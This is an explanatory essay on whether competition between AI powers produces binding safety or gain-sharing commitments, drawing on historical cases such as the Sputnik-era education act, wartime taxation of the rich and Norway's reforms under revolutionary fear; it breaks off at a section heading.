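# Does competition between AI powers produce binding commitments on safety or on sharing the gains?

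## What is the claim, and what counts as a binding commitment?

Governments that face a powerful foreign rival sometimes grant their citizens things they had long refused, and some historians and political scientists think the rivalry is the reason. They argue that a state that needs soldiers, taxpayers and loyal workers has to give them something in return, and that states have given them votes, social insurance and taxes on the rich. The historian Eric Hobsbawm, for example, held that fear of communism pushed Western governments into reforming capitalism. The equivalent claim about artificial intelligence (AI) is that competition between the leading states will force each of them to accept rules that protect the public from the technology, and to share out its gains.

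Many people in politics and industry draw the opposite lesson and think a country in a race must do without such rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice" and documents how often officials and companies appeal to it. Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris in February 2025 that too much regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". That May, the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which never became law. Its backers warned that without it the country would lose to China. Abiri thinks the reasoning is mistaken and survives because it suits companies that want no oversight and politicians who want a simple story. If he is right about why it survives, rivalry may not cause deregulation either, and may only be a convenient argument for it.

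An AI power is any state or bloc that builds advanced AI or sets the terms on which others build it. The United States and China build the most advanced systems, as Sheehan (2026) notes in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*. The European Union matters mainly because American companies that want its market are subject to its rules and fines. The powers compete over models, the chips that train them, and whose rules prevail. The American lead in models may be thin. Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* cites a US Commerce Department analysis from the spring of 2026 that put DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, about eight months behind the best American ones. The United States also leads in chips and uses export controls to protect that lead, which are legal limits on selling goods or technology to named countries or buyers.

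Axios also reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said in May 2026 that Washington and Beijing would set up some protocol on AI safety, and that they could do so only because the United States was ahead. His remark fits neither the claim nor its opposite. If he meant it, a country has room for safety when it holds a comfortable lead but not when it is under pressure.

The claim is about decisions each country makes at home, which don't require a treaty. Sheehan thinks that enforceable, mutually binding agreements are probably out of reach for now, and that these domestic decisions will have the most effect.

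### A scale of bindingness

A commitment is binding if the party bound by it cannot drop it at will and someone else can enforce it with a penalty or a remedy. Public promises about AI vary widely in how far they meet this standard.

| Form | Who can enforce it | How it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | Nobody | The speaker says something else |
| Voluntary pledge | Nobody with legal power, though critics can embarrass the signer | The signer withdraws, or quietly stops |
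| Executive order | The head of government, over officials | That leader or a successor revokes it |
| Licence or contract condition | The agency or customer that granted the licence or contract | The term runs out, or the parties renegotiate |
| Regulation | A regulator, through fines or bans | The agency repeals it by whatever procedure the law prescribes |
| Statute with penalties | Regulators, prosecutors and courts | The legislature repeals it, or stops paying for its enforcement |
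| Statute with a record of enforcement | Regulators, prosecutors and courts that have already used it | The legislature repeals it, over the objections of people who rely on it |

Speeches and voluntary pledges do not meet the definition, and that includes the White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026. Executive orders are harder to classify. Officials must obey an order while it is in force, and it can change what a whole government buys, tests and publishes. But a president can cancel it, so it fails the last part of the definition. A licence condition meets the definition, at least for the company that holds the licence. The table separates enforced statutes from unenforced ones because when no regulator has ever imposed a penalty, it is unclear whether one will, and a company may reasonably guess that it will never have to pay.

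It also matters whom a rule binds. According to Sheehan, China has had mandatory registration and testing of AI models for several years, and its regulators keep revising the system. It binds Chinese companies, which cannot opt out, but very little in it binds the government, which can tighten or loosen it as it likes. A democratic legislature has some of the same freedom, since it can repeal its own laws, though more slowly and in public. A promise is hard to believe when whoever made it can break it once the pressure has passed, which political scientists call the commitment problem. Concessions made under foreign pressure have this problem because that pressure does pass.

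### Safety, security and distribution

Technology races produce many laws that give the public nothing. A security rule, such as the American controls on advanced chips, keeps technology, chips or secrets from a foreign rival. A safety rule, such as a duty to test a model for dangerous abilities before release, protects the public from harm by AI systems, whoever builds them. A distributional commitment obliges someone to pass part of AI's gains to workers, citizens or the treasury, or to shield them from its costs.

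Counting security rules as safety rules would make the claim too easy to satisfy. Rival states clearly do pass laws against leaking technology to each other, and because these laws can carry heavy penalties, they are among the most binding forms, near the bottom of the table. But they don't make Americans any safer from American models. Some rules serve both purposes. A law that makes developers guard their models against theft, for example, keeps the models from ordinary criminals as well as foreign intelligence services. A rule like this is at least partly a safety rule if it would still protect somebody were the rival to disappear, and a security rule if it would then serve no purpose.

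### Testing for cause

A rule can be enforceable even if competition played no part in producing it. Four questions help to settle whether competition produced a given rule.

Four questions help test whether competition between AI powers produced a rule. The first is whether the rule followed a change in the rivalry. This is the easiest to check but proves little alone, since in a busy year any new law will follow some event. The second is whether the people who made the rule cited the rival. This is weak evidence, because legislators can cite a rival to win support for a bill they already wanted. The third is whether powers under more pressure did more. A clear answer would be stronger evidence than the first two together, but there are few AI powers, and they differ in many ways besides the pressure on them. The fourth is whether domestic causes would have been enough. We can't observe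 what would have happened without the rival, but sometimes there is a fair substitute, when the same proposal failed before the rivalry intensified and passed afterwards.

The same questions apply to claims that competition prevents binding commitments. If a politician blocks a safety rule and blames China, that alone does not show that China was his reason.

### Sputnik and the National Defense Education Act

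On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. On 2 September 1958 President Eisenhower signed the *National Defense Education Act of 1958*, which put federal money into schools and universities on a scale that Congress had refused for years. The Act shows how the two tests work on a case where many of the facts are on record.

Congress authorised about $295 million over four years for student loans and $300 million for strengthening the teaching of science, mathematics and modern languages, most of it for equipment. A student in need could borrow up to $1,000 a year and $5,000 in all. The loans carried no interest during study and 3 per cent afterwards, and borrowers had ten years to repay, starting a year after they left. Those who taught in public schools could have a tenth of the debt cancelled for each year of service, up to half. The Act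 also created 5,500 graduate fellowships, which paid $2,000 in the first year, and provided smaller sums for language centres, school counselling, technical training and research on educational television. The sums named in the Act total roughly $847 million. The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, gives $887 million. The gap may be because Congress set no figure for the fellowships.

The Act was a statute, and a state whose plan the federal Commissioner of Education rejected could go to a federal court within sixty days, which could compel him to act. Students had weaker protection. Colleges had to make loans reasonably available to those who qualified, but only as far as the money went. That money depended on Congress, because an authorisation merely permits a later Congress to appropriate funds, so Congress could end this kind of commitment without repealing it. Most of the programmes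 were to run for four years, but they lasted longer than the fright did. In 1964 Congress extended the Act by three years and raised the yearly sum for loans from $135 million to $163.3 million, rising to $195 million by 1968, as Physics Today reported in *NDEA extension* (1964). Yet an editorial note in the US Code, reprinted on the website CustomsMobile, records that the programmes have gone without funding for a number of years.

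The Act did follow Sputnik, though less directly than the usual story has it. In 1958, Time's *Dead Calm for Federal Aid* reported that the cry for better education had faded to "a whisper" on Capitol Hill, with bills stuck in committee in both chambers as Congress hurried towards adjournment. It is also uncertain when the effort began. Stewart McClure, chief clerk of the Senate committee that handled education, wrote the memorandum urging his chairman, Lister Hill of Alabama, to use the opportunity. A Senate history page, quoted by the scholarly website STS Infrastructures, dates the memorandum to the day of the launch. But in *The National Defense Education Act* (1983), an interview recorded by the Senate Historical Office, McClure remembered his colleagues finishing their list of proposals by mid-December, three or four weeks after they set to work, which suggests they began in November.

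The Act's sponsors did cite the rival. In the Act's findings, Congress declared that a "present emergency" demanded more education and that the country's defence depended on mastering modern techniques, but it named no foreign state. The House Committee on Education and Labor, in its report *National Defense Education Act of 1958* (1958), traced the challenge to "the forces of totalitarianism" and warned that the Soviet Union was moving ahead rapidly in language teaching while fewer than 15 per cent of American public high-school students were studying any modern foreign language.

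McClure said openly that he had invented the "God-awful title" himself and that it had nothing to do with what education is for, but he asked, "How could you attack it?" When opponents accused the sponsors of socialism, they could call Edward Teller, the hydrogen bomb physicist, as a witness. The citations are therefore poor evidence of what the sponsors wanted, but better evidence of what they thought would persuade everyone else.

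One country's law cannot show whether countries under more pressure did more. The nearest substitute is to compare what the Act funded with what it did not. According to McClure, the education lobby had chiefly wanted federal money for school buildings and teachers' salaries. The Act gave no general aid for either. It paid for minor remodelling of laboratories and similar rooms, and it let states spend their technical-training grants on teachers' salaries, but only for courses in fields necessary for national defence. Its equipment grants covered science, mathematics and modern languages, the subjects in which Americans feared they were behind, and Congress excluded textbooks from them. This is roughly what we would expect if Sputnik changed the law's substance as well as its title. But the fit is loose, because students of any subject could borrow, although colleges had to give special consideration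 to future teachers and to those strong in science, mathematics, engineering or languages.

The pressure was not enough to save the scholarships. The House committee had proposed $17.5 million a year for new ones, enough for about 23,000 students in each yearly intake, but the House removed them. According to McClure, the bill's managers had let the fight narrow to scholarships so that they could lose on that point and keep the rest. The loans ended up more generous than in the committee's version, which charged 2 per cent during study and 4 per cent later. In the same anxious months, Congress also required anyone receiving money under the Act to swear loyalty to the United States and sign an affidavit disclaiming belief in its violent overthrow. McClure blamed the requirement on a Republican aide who hoped to impress Senator Barry Goldwater.

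The remaining causes were domestic, and they were strong. The post-war baby boom had filled the schools. Representative Carl Elliott of Alabama, who became the bill's sponsor in the House, had gone to Congress to create scholarships and kept introducing education bills, as WHYY recounts in *Why Sputnik's signal still reverberates in U.S. classrooms*. A House subcommittee was hearing evidence on student loans in Eau Claire, Wisconsin, on 28 October 1957, little more than three weeks after the launch. But in each of the three previous Congresses, the Senate had passed federal aid to education and the House had let it die. McClure blamed the Chamber of Commerce, a hostile Rules Committee, and quarrels over race and religion, since an amendment against racial discrimination could defeat a school bill by itself. Presenting the bill as a defence measure avoided those quarrels. McClure agreed when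 his interviewer suggested that this had freed Hill to act on education, which the race issue had kept him from touching.

McClure is not a neutral witness, because he was describing the achievement he was proudest of, twenty-five years later. He conceded that somebody else would probably have had the same idea within a week. The proposal that passed was also not quite the "same proposal" that had failed. The U.S. Senate's *Stewart E. McClure*, a short summary of his career, says he repackaged a bill already under consideration, but he described a new draft that staff put together in Montgomery, Alabama, from the suggestions of scientists, engineers and language teachers. The earlier bills had been about general aid to schools, which still did not pass in 1958. Most plausibly, Sputnik broke a deadlock in the House for the part of the old programme that its supporters could present as defence.

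## How could a foreign rival force concessions at home?

Political scientists often explain a country's foreign policy by who governs it and whose interests they serve. In *The second image reversed*, Gourevitch (1978) instead asked how far a country's position among other countries shapes its domestic politics. His short answer was that "political development is shaped by war and trade". The title refers to the theorist Kenneth Waltz's three "images", or levels, of explanation for war, the second of which is the internal make-up of states.

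One of Gourevitch's examples suggests that the same foreign pressure can change politics in different directions. Between 1873 and 1896, farms and factories produced so much more that prices fell around the world. In Britain, cheap foreign grain weakened the landed aristocracy and, in Gourevitch's account, hastened the secret ballot and a wider vote. In France and Germany, landowners and industrialists obtained tariffs instead, which strengthened the French Republic and steadied Bismarck's new empire. Gourevitch was also trying to explain types of regime and the coalitions behind them, and he left single policies aside. More steps lie between the international system and a single policy, such as a law on testing AI models, and each of them can fail.

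A foreign rival can force concessions only if it makes the government need something that someone at home can withhold.

### Soldiers, taxes and labour

In *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, Tilly (1985) described the oldest version of this bargain, drawing on European history and especially on France after 1600. Rulers fought wars to hold off or defeat their competitors, but the wars cost more than they had. Conquest, asset sales and seizure helped only for a while, so rulers came to need regular taxes and credit. Tilly argues that popular resistance then forced them to concede protection and accept limits on their own power. Nobody planned the resulting states, and few rulers foresaw them.

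Rulers made concessions to those who had what they needed. Kings could not govern through their own officials alone, so they won the support of local lords with tax exemptions, honorific offices and claims on the treasury. These too were concessions made under the pressure of war, and they did nothing for the peasants. Tilly warned that his essay offered "no evidence worthy of the name", so it is best read as an outline of how the bargain might work.

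Mass mobilisation, the drafting of a large share of a population into an army or war production, changes whom the government needs. The political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage think it also changes what people regard as a fair tax. They argue that a government that drafts the poor must also tax the rich. A draft takes the labour, and sometimes the lives, of young men who mostly own little. Owners of capital stay at home and may even earn more, because the army buys what their factories make. Heavy taxes on high incomes, inheritances and war profits can compensate for the state's unequal treatment of its citizens. This argument can persuade people who would reject the same taxes in peacetime as a penalty on success.

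The argument has to be tested against tax records, but it also has limits in theory. It applies only when the sacrifice is large and falls unequally. Governments that compete using a small professional army, or engineers, don't require that kind of sacrifice. The claim to compensation also presumably weakens as memories of the war fade.

Workers have some leverage even if nobody cares about fairness. A government that needs full output from its arms factories has good reason to avoid strikes, and workers who know this can ask for more. All these bargains depend on the government needing a great many people, and AI may change that.

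### The rival as an example

A rival can also be dangerous because people at home might prefer its system. In regime competition, each side tries to show that its social system serves people better. *Guns and Butter?* (Obinger and Schmitt, 2011) describes how this could have led both sides in the Cold War to spend more on welfare. In its account, a government can win acceptance by letting people take part in decisions or by delivering things they want, such as pensions and health care. Democracies can do both, but communist governments could offer little participation, so they relied more on delivering benefits.

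People in both blocs could compare their own system with the rival's. Many people in Western Europe remembered the mass unemployment of the 1930s, and the communist countries guaranteed jobs for life. Communist parties in countries such as France and Italy won votes by pointing to that contrast. In the East, people knew that Westerners lived better, and those who could leave often did. About 3.6 million people, mostly young and skilled, moved from East to West Germany before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961. East Germany's rulers used both welfare benefits and the wall to keep such people from leaving.

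Obinger and Schmitt draw predictions from this, which makes it easier to test than Hobsbawm's general appeal to fear. If comparison is the cause, the pressure should be strongest in countries next to the rival bloc, where people can watch its television. It should also come mainly from the bloc's larger economies, since people notice these.

People can prefer another country's system without threatening their own government. In *Reforming to Survive*, Rasmussen and Knutsen argue that elites take a threat of revolution seriously when they can see that their opponents have the means to attempt one and want it rather than reform. After 1917 the Bolsheviks in Russia helped create all of these conditions abroad. Through the Communist International, or Comintern, which they founded in 1919, they offered foreign parties money and contacts and strengthened the radicals within them. They also chose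 carefully whom to invite, so a party's enemies could judge how radical it was by whether Moscow had invited it.

AI has no obvious equivalent. Voters may envy another country's AI rules or its cheaper services, but hardly anyone would overthrow a government to get them. Voters are more likely to apply pressure through elections, which is weaker than the threat of revolution.

Governments also compete for the good opinion of people in third countries, because they want allies, customers, military bases and votes in international bodies. This gives them an extra reason to end practices that embarrass them abroad, such as racial segregation in the United States during the Cold War. But foreigners mostly see announcements and scandals, and seldom know whether a regulator has enough inspectors. This mechanism should therefore favour visible measures, which may include a statute or just a well-publicised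 speech. Foreign buyers of AI systems could be more demanding, since they can ask for proof that a product is safe before they pay for it.

### A threat without the money to meet it

A ruler with oil revenues can often pay for an army and keep the population content. Doner, Ritchie and Slater (2005), in *Systemic Vulnerability and the Origins of Developmental States*, consider rulers who could not do both. They define systemic vulnerability as the combination of an external threat, a severe shortage of resources, and a restive population whose support the ruler has to win with "side payments", or benefits for particular groups. A government might survive any one of these without changing much, but all three together leave it few options. Taking more from the population to pay for defence would invite unrest while the external threat remains, and the government has no spare money to hand out.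 It has to make the economy grow, which takes a competent civil service that can work with organised business.

On this account, South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore built such states because their rulers faced all three conditions at once. The rulers of Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines and Thailand never did, and they could hold their coalitions together without building such states.

Governments could offer land as a side payment. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) reports that South Korea redistributed half of its farmland under its 1949 reform, and Taiwan about a quarter between 1949 and 1953. It quotes Taiwan's governor, Ch'en Ch'eng, recalling a fear that the Communists would exploit unrest in the villages. Neither country became a democracy until much later, but land is a fairly durable concession because it is hard to take a field back from a family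 that farms it.

Doner, Ritchie and Slater argue that East Asian governments conceded most when they were most vulnerable. Their theory, called systemic vulnerability, fits badly with the American treasury secretary's remark that Washington could discuss AI safety with Beijing only because the United States was ahead. But the theory also requires a shortage of money and a population close to revolt, and neither the United States nor China obviously meets those conditions.

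### Pressure in the other direction

Rivalry can also reduce what a government gives its people, most simply because money spent on missiles cannot pay for pensions. But budgets are not fixed, and a foreign threat can persuade people to accept higher taxes and more public debt. Obinger and Schmitt cite a description of Cold War policy in the West as "butter and guns", with social concessions at home alongside wars abroad. The effect on social spending therefore depends on whether the threat raises more money than the arms cost.

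With safety rules, time may be scarcer than money. A developer that must test a model for three months before releasing it loses three months to a competitor that does not, and a tax cannot recover that time.

Rivalry also makes dissent look disloyal. Tilly compares governments to protection rackets, in which a gangster creates a danger and then charges for removing it. He thinks many governments qualify, because they "simulate, stimulate, or even fabricate" threats of war, and because their repression and taxes are often the largest threat to their citizens' livelihoods. He adds that their defenders call people who complain about the price of protection subversives. The loyalty oath in the *National Defense Education Act of 1958* reflected some of the same suspicion of dissent.

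Even a real threat does not ensure that the public gets anything back. Tilly borrows a calculation from the economic historian Frederic Lane. If a prince collects 75 million pounds in taxes to hold off his enemies and keep order, but can do so for 50 million, he keeps 25 million. Citizens who controlled the government would try to hold down both the cost and the surplus. A monarch would try to maximize the surplus, and officials who owned the government would also raise their own pay. The threat helps any of these rulers collect taxes, but who benefits depends on who held power before the threat appeared.

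Competition can even reward the concentration of power. Gourevitch recounts the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron's argument about countries that industrialised late. Britain had begun with small textile machines, which private owners could afford. By the time Germany was catching up, industry meant steelworks and chemical plants, and German banks and the state organised the investment centrally. This worked so well that Germany had passed Britain by about 1900. The sociologist Barrington Moore added that surviving pre-industrial classes and institutions helped Germany and Japan catch up quickly, but also left both countries more vulnerable to fascism. Advanced AI resembles steel more than textiles, because very few organisations can afford to build it.

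### Why a promise may not be enough

A government that decides to concede something gives up less by making a promise than by making a binding commitment, because it can break the promise later. Acemoglu and Robinson asked why rich elites in the nineteenth century gave the vote to poorer people, who would then use it to tax them, when the elites could have handed out money and kept their power. Their answer is that poorer people had no reason to expect the money to continue once they stopped being a threat. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), explaining the economics prize that the two shared with Simon Johnson, described this commitment problem as a reason why harmful institutions persist.

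In the model, a small elite governs a poor majority. The majority could carry out a revolution in some periods but would gain nothing by trying in others. When revolution is a threat, the elite can extend the vote permanently, or keep power and transfer some income to the poor. The poor then decide whether to revolt. When there is no threat, the elite transfers nothing because it is not forced to.

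A simplified version needs only four quantities. Let T be the extra income that the poor receive in a period of threat, and let q be the probability that any later period brings another threat. Let R be the extra income they would have in every period after a revolution. The discount factor b measures how much they value income one period from now compared with income today. Revolution is then worth

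R + bR + b²R + ... = R/(1 − b).

If they accept the promise instead, they receive T now and can expect qT on average in each later period, which is worth

T + bqT/(1 − b).

Multiplying both by (1 − b) shows that the promise is enough only if

T(1 − b + bq) ≥ R.

With the illustrative values T = 10, R = 4 and b = 0.9, the condition becomes 1 + 9q ≥ 4, so promises fail when q is below one third.

| Chance that a later period brings a threat (q) | Value of the promise | Value of revolution | What the poor do if they get only the promise |
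|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 19 | 40 | Revolt |
| 1/3 | 40 | 40 | Either |
| 0.5 | 55 | 40 | Accept |
| 1 | 100 | 40 | Accept |

In the first row, the elite offers 10 today, two and a half times what a revolution would yield per period, but the poor refuse because they expect to wait a long time for the next payment. The vote solves this problem because a poor majority that controls taxation can give itself 10 in every period, which is worth 100. When q is 0.5, the elite can keep its power by paying only about 7.3 each time.

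So a rare threat calls for binding institutions, while revocable favours are enough to meet a constant one. Most people would guess the reverse, that the best-organised movements win the most lasting reforms. Acemoglu and Robinson think the difference between rare and constant threats explains why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, got a welfare state before real democracy, while Britain and France, with weaker labour movements, extended the vote.

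The vote binds the elite because it changes who makes the next decision. A law that lets citizens sue, or gives an independent regulator its own powers, binds them less than the vote but more than an ordinary statute does. Statutes can also last for less formal reasons. Rasmussen and Knutsen found that when the fear of revolution faded in Norway in 1923 and 1924, the social policies already in effect survived, although parliament could have repealed them. Policies that politicians had only promised never took effect.

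The model is very simple, and its result depends on several assumptions. The elite and the poor each act as one person, and the poor have no trouble organising. The elite cannot use repression to prevent a revolution, and revolutions always succeed and leave the elite with nothing. One threat does not make the next more likely. Everybody looks ahead and calculates correctly. In the example, R must also lie between 1 and 10, because below 1 a single payment would satisfy the poor and above 10 even the vote would not.

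Acemoglu and Robinson also assume that nobody can take the vote away once it has been granted, but the history they recount gives a reason to doubt this. France introduced universal male suffrage after the revolution of 1848, and in 1850 new restrictions removed 2.8 million men from the rolls. They reply that excluding people is difficult once parties have formed, which is true but doesn't make the vote permanent.

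Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) also issued a correction to the result under the same title. *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020), a comment in the Journal of Politics, identifies the corrected part as Proposition 1, which separates rare threats from frequent ones. In the example, suppose that q is 0.2 and the poor expect to get the vote at the next threat. A payment of 10 today plus that prospect is then worth about 74 to them, well above the 40 from revolution, so they would accept it and the elite could delay. But the elite would have the same reason to delay next time, and the poor can foresee that. Neither certain reform nor certain delay is stable. With these numbers, the elite is sure to extend the vote at once only if q is below about 1 in 21. Between that and one third, it might reform at one threat and not at another.

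Russia offers a test of the argument about frequency. In 1864 Tsar Alexander II created elected local assemblies that could tax and spend on schools and health care, and the law fixed how many seats the peasants had in each district. Dower, Finkel and colleagues (2017), in *Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies*, compared those seats with records of peasant unrest from 1851 to 1863. Peasants got fewer seats where unrest had been more frequent, as Acemoglu and Robinson would predict, but Acemoglu and Robinson's explanation did not hold up. If peasants without an assembly had to rely on the threat of unrest to get anything, unrest should have done more for rural schooling in districts without one, but Dower and colleagues found the opposite. Perhaps officials just did not want rebellious peasants in charge of local budgets.

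It is also doubtful that elites calculate. Treisman (2020), in *Democracy by Mistake*, examined every democratisation between 1800 and 2015 and found that some were deliberate choices but most look messier. Acemoglu and Robinson quote the best-known British witness, Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the reform bill of 1831, as saying that he wanted to prevent the need for revolution. Osborne (2024), in a comment on that passage, argues that they misread him.

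The threat in the model comes from the country's own people, so a foreign rival matters only if it changes their position. A rival can do this by winning a war. Dower and colleagues describe how defeat in the Crimean War exposed Russia's backwardness and increased peasant unrest, after which Alexander II declared that it was better to abolish serfdom from above than to wait for it to happen from below. A rival can also make the alternative look more attractive, which raises R. If R rises from 4 to 6 in the example, promises fail whenever q is below five ninths, so the elite is more likely to need a binding commitment. But a rival that keeps the population dangerous year after year raises q, which makes revocable favours sufficient. A long, steady rivalry might therefore produce many concessions but very little binding law.

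## Did war and the fear of revolution bring taxes on the rich, votes and social insurance?

Germany created the first national system of compulsory social insurance in the 1880s, largely because Chancellor Otto von Bismarck was worried about socialists at home. In 1878 the Reichstag, the German parliament, passed his ban on socialist associations, meetings and newspapers. It then created insurance against sickness in 1883, industrial accidents in 1884, and disability and old age in 1889. Bismarck openly linked the ban and the insurance in November 1881, when he read the Reichstag a message from the emperor saying that the government would promote workers' welfare as well as repress the socialists.

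Germany was at peace throughout, which shows that a government can make a large concession without a foreign rival forcing it to. Foreign events still had some influence. Bismarck told the Reichstag in 1878 that he had first recognised the danger of socialism when the socialist August Bebel praised the Paris Commune, the revolutionary government that held Paris for two months in 1871. In Austria, military leaders' worries about the fitness of recruits helped inspire early labour protection and social insurance, according to *Warfare spurred on the welfare state in the 20th century* (Starke, 2018).

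The German insurance was a binding commitment, because employers had to contribute and insured workers had a legal right to their benefits. The Reichstag let the ban on socialist organisations lapse in 1890, but the insurance outlasted Bismarck and the empire. It did not achieve Bismarck's aim of weakening the socialists. They voted against the laws, and their party's vote rose from about 310,000 in 1881 to 1.4 million in 1890.

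### Mass armies and taxes on the rich

The best evidence that conflict between states produced concessions comes from tax records. *Taxing the Rich* (Scheve and Stasavage, 2015) collected top income tax rates in 20 countries from 1800 to 2013, and top inheritance tax rates in 19, and tested whether they rose after a country mobilised for a mass war. Juliana Londoño Vélez used some of the same data and defined a mass mobilisation war as one in which more than 2 per cent of the population served in the military (abstract in Marginal Revolution, *Does war drive progressive income taxation?*, 2015).

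Comparing each country with itself over time, Scheve and Stasavage found that top income tax rates rose by about 17 percentage points after mobilisation. When they controlled instead for the tax rate five years earlier, the estimate was about 15 points. During the First World War, top rates rose much further in countries that mobilised than in those that did not. The American top rate rose from 7 per cent in 1913 to 77 per cent in 1918.

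They found no sign that giving all men the vote raised taxes on the rich, although many people assume that poor voters will tax the rich once they can. Scheve and Stasavage, in *Democracy, War, and Wealth*, found the same for inheritance taxes between 1816 and 2000. Even a weak administration can collect inheritance taxes, so a lack of administrative capacity is unlikely to explain why some nineteenth-century governments left large fortunes alone.

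Everyone paid more in wartime, but the rich paid much more. Scheve and Stasavage reproduce estimates of total taxes as a share of income for British people at different income levels.

| Annual income | 1913 | 1918 | 1937 | 1941 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £100 | 5.4% | 9.9% | 10.4% | 19.1% |
| £1,000 | 5.2% | 16.9% | 11.8% | 32.2% |
| £10,000 | 8.0% | 42.5% | 39.1% | 68.3% |
| £50,000 | 8.4% | 50.6% | 56.7% | 90.7% |

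In 1913 a person with £50,000 a year paid only a slightly larger share of their income in tax than a person with £100. By 1918 the share was about five times as large. The old system did not return in almost twenty years of peace, and the richest group was paying even more in 1937.

Scheve and Stasavage dispute that governments taxed the rich simply because wars are expensive and the rich have the money, because the governments in the worst financial trouble were not the ones that did so. According to Good Authority, a site where political scientists write about research, they found that war raised taxes on the rich only when it involved mass mobilisation. If cost were the whole explanation, expensive wars with small armies should have raised those taxes too.

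Canada is a good example of how conscription could lead to an income tax. Its Conservative government at first relied on volunteers and paid for the war with tariffs, consumption taxes and debt, adding a tax on war profits in 1916. In April 1917 the finance minister was still rejecting an income tax. The government announced conscription in May and introduced income tax legislation in July. Labour organisations had responded to the draft by demanding the "conscription of wealth", and in that autumn's election the Liberals complained that the government conscripted "human life only". The war was also getting more expensive, so the timing does not rule out cost as the reason for the tax. But Canada had fought for almost three years without a draft or an income tax, and then got both within a few months.

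The draft may not be essential. In 1914, when the British army was still all-volunteer, the chancellor of the exchequer, David Lloyd George, argued that men who could not volunteer would not grudge "a fair share of their possessions".

In Scheve and Stasavage's main results, left-wing governments by themselves added only about two to four percentage points to the top tax rate, which gives limited support to party politics as a rival explanation. They seem to have mattered more in combination with war. In one model, mobilisation added about 24 points in countries with competitive elections and about 1 point in countries without them. In the other model, that gap is smaller and could be due to chance, but war had a larger effect under left-wing governments than under others. The most natural reading is that war gave people a strong argument for taxing the rich, and that the argument worked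 best where politicians needed votes.

In *War, inequality, and taxation*, a study of up to 18 countries, Dorr and Shin (2020) add another condition. They argue that mass warfare raises taxes on the rich only if the rich lack the economic resources to prevent it, because the rich resist harder in wartime, when they expect to lose part of their wealth. Scheve and Stasavage had considered whether war simply weakens the rich, and rejected the idea because Britain and the United States, where the war destroyed little property, responded as strongly as France. This is a fair reply about physical destruction, but it is less convincing about inflation or lost foreign investments, which can ruin a rich family even if its physical property is undamaged.

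Tchaouchev (2025), in *The Costs of War*, objects that comparisons between countries cannot show which effect of war raises taxes. A large war brings casualties, debts and a bigger state at the same time, and any of these could raise taxes. He looks instead at whether the parts of Britain that lost more men in the First World War later demanded more progressive taxation, which is a closer test of the fairness argument.

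The high rates lasted for some time but were not permanent. In the model that accounts for earlier rates, about four-fifths of any increase remains after five years and about half after fifteen, other things being equal. Londoño Vélez also found that the effect did not vanish when the war ended. But the American top rate fell to 25 per cent by 1925, before another war raised it to 94 per cent. EuropeNow's *Taxing the Rich*, a review of Scheve and Stasavage's book, says supporters of progressive taxes were increasingly on the defensive once memories of the wars faded.

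### Social insurance in wartime

Governments at war also made concessions to workers. Starke describes how Germany and Austria, which were not democracies, recognised trade unions during the First World War because they needed to prevent unrest at home. That recognition helped lead to unemployment insurance, which nearly every Western country had in some form by 1940.

Japan had no significant labour movement, so neither unions nor fear of revolution explains its reforms very well. The demand came from inside the state. The military lobbied hard for a Ministry of Health and Welfare, which the government set up in 1938, during the war with China. National health insurance, public pensions and unemployment relief soon followed.

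Some wartime spending was closer to compensation for damage than to a concession. After 1918 Germany had to support 1.5 million disabled ex-servicemen, half a million war widows and almost two million orphans, and spending on veterans took up to 20 per cent of the budget. The effect of war is also easy to overstate. Starke points out that Britain's National Insurance had important foundations from before the Second World War and that the main addition in the 1940s was health services, though people in Britain often trace their welfare state to the Beveridge Report of 1942.

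### Norway's fear of revolution

Norway stayed neutral in the First World War, so it is a good place to study the effect of revolutionary fear without a mass war. In *Bolshevik Origins of Social Policies*, Rasmussen and Knutsen examine Norwegian politics from 1915 to 1924, partly for this reason and partly because they are Norwegian and could use the archives. Radicals took over the leadership of the Labour Party in 1918, and the party joined the Comintern in 1919. Rasmussen and Knutsen report that in 1920 the Conservative prime minister, Otto Halvorsen, said that people were expecting "the hardest of civil wars" and set out who should take over if a coup removed the government.

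Workers had wanted an eight-hour day for decades. Parliament refused it in 1909 and 1915, then passed it unanimously in 1919. The head of the main employers' federation said the federation would once have fought such a demand with every means it had, but now had to give up some of its old principles.

In Norway, the same business owners and politicians who had resisted the reforms later accepted them. This is hard to reconcile with the theory that employers favour social policy because it makes workers more willing to learn specialised skills. As Rasmussen and Knutsen point out, that theory predicts a split between employers who need such skills and those who do not.

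The elites also changed an electoral system that favoured them. Norway elected its parliament in single-member districts with a second round, in which Liberals and Conservatives could unite behind the candidate most likely to beat Labour. The Liberal prime minister, Gunnar Knudsen, acknowledged that Labour had won 18 seats, when it would have won 41 in proportion to its votes. He resisted reform between 1911 and 1915 and began to give way in August 1918, four months after the radicals took control of the Labour party. Fredrik Stang, a leading Conservative, wrote that the choice was "between electoral reform or revolution and civil war". Parliament adopted proportional representation in 1919. After the 1921 election Martin Tranmæl, the leading radical, conceded that workers had again become more interested in parliamentary methods.

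Knudsen was trying to persuade his own party to give up seats, so he had a reason to exaggerate the danger. The employers' change of position is more convincing evidence, since a shorter working day cost them money. Rasmussen and Knutsen are also careful about a reform that seems to fit perfectly, the end of the rule that barred Norwegians on poor relief from voting. People on relief made up 4.2 per cent of the population in 1915. Parliament narrowly voted to keep the rule in 1916 and abolished it with no votes against in 1919. But Rasmussen and Knutsen found no direct evidence that fear of revolution had changed anyone's mind, and the exceptions parliament made in 1916 may simply have made the rule unworkable.

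Old-age pensions came up too late for the fear of revolution to secure them. In November 1923 Norway's Conservative minister of social affairs defended them as "policy aimed at the preservation of society", and parliament approved them in principle. By then a major strike had failed, and Labour was leaving the Comintern. Parliament never held the further vote needed to put the pensions into effect, and Norwegians waited until 1936, when a Labour government revived the plan with lower benefits. Plans to socialise industry had also failed.

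### Using Comintern invitations to measure fear

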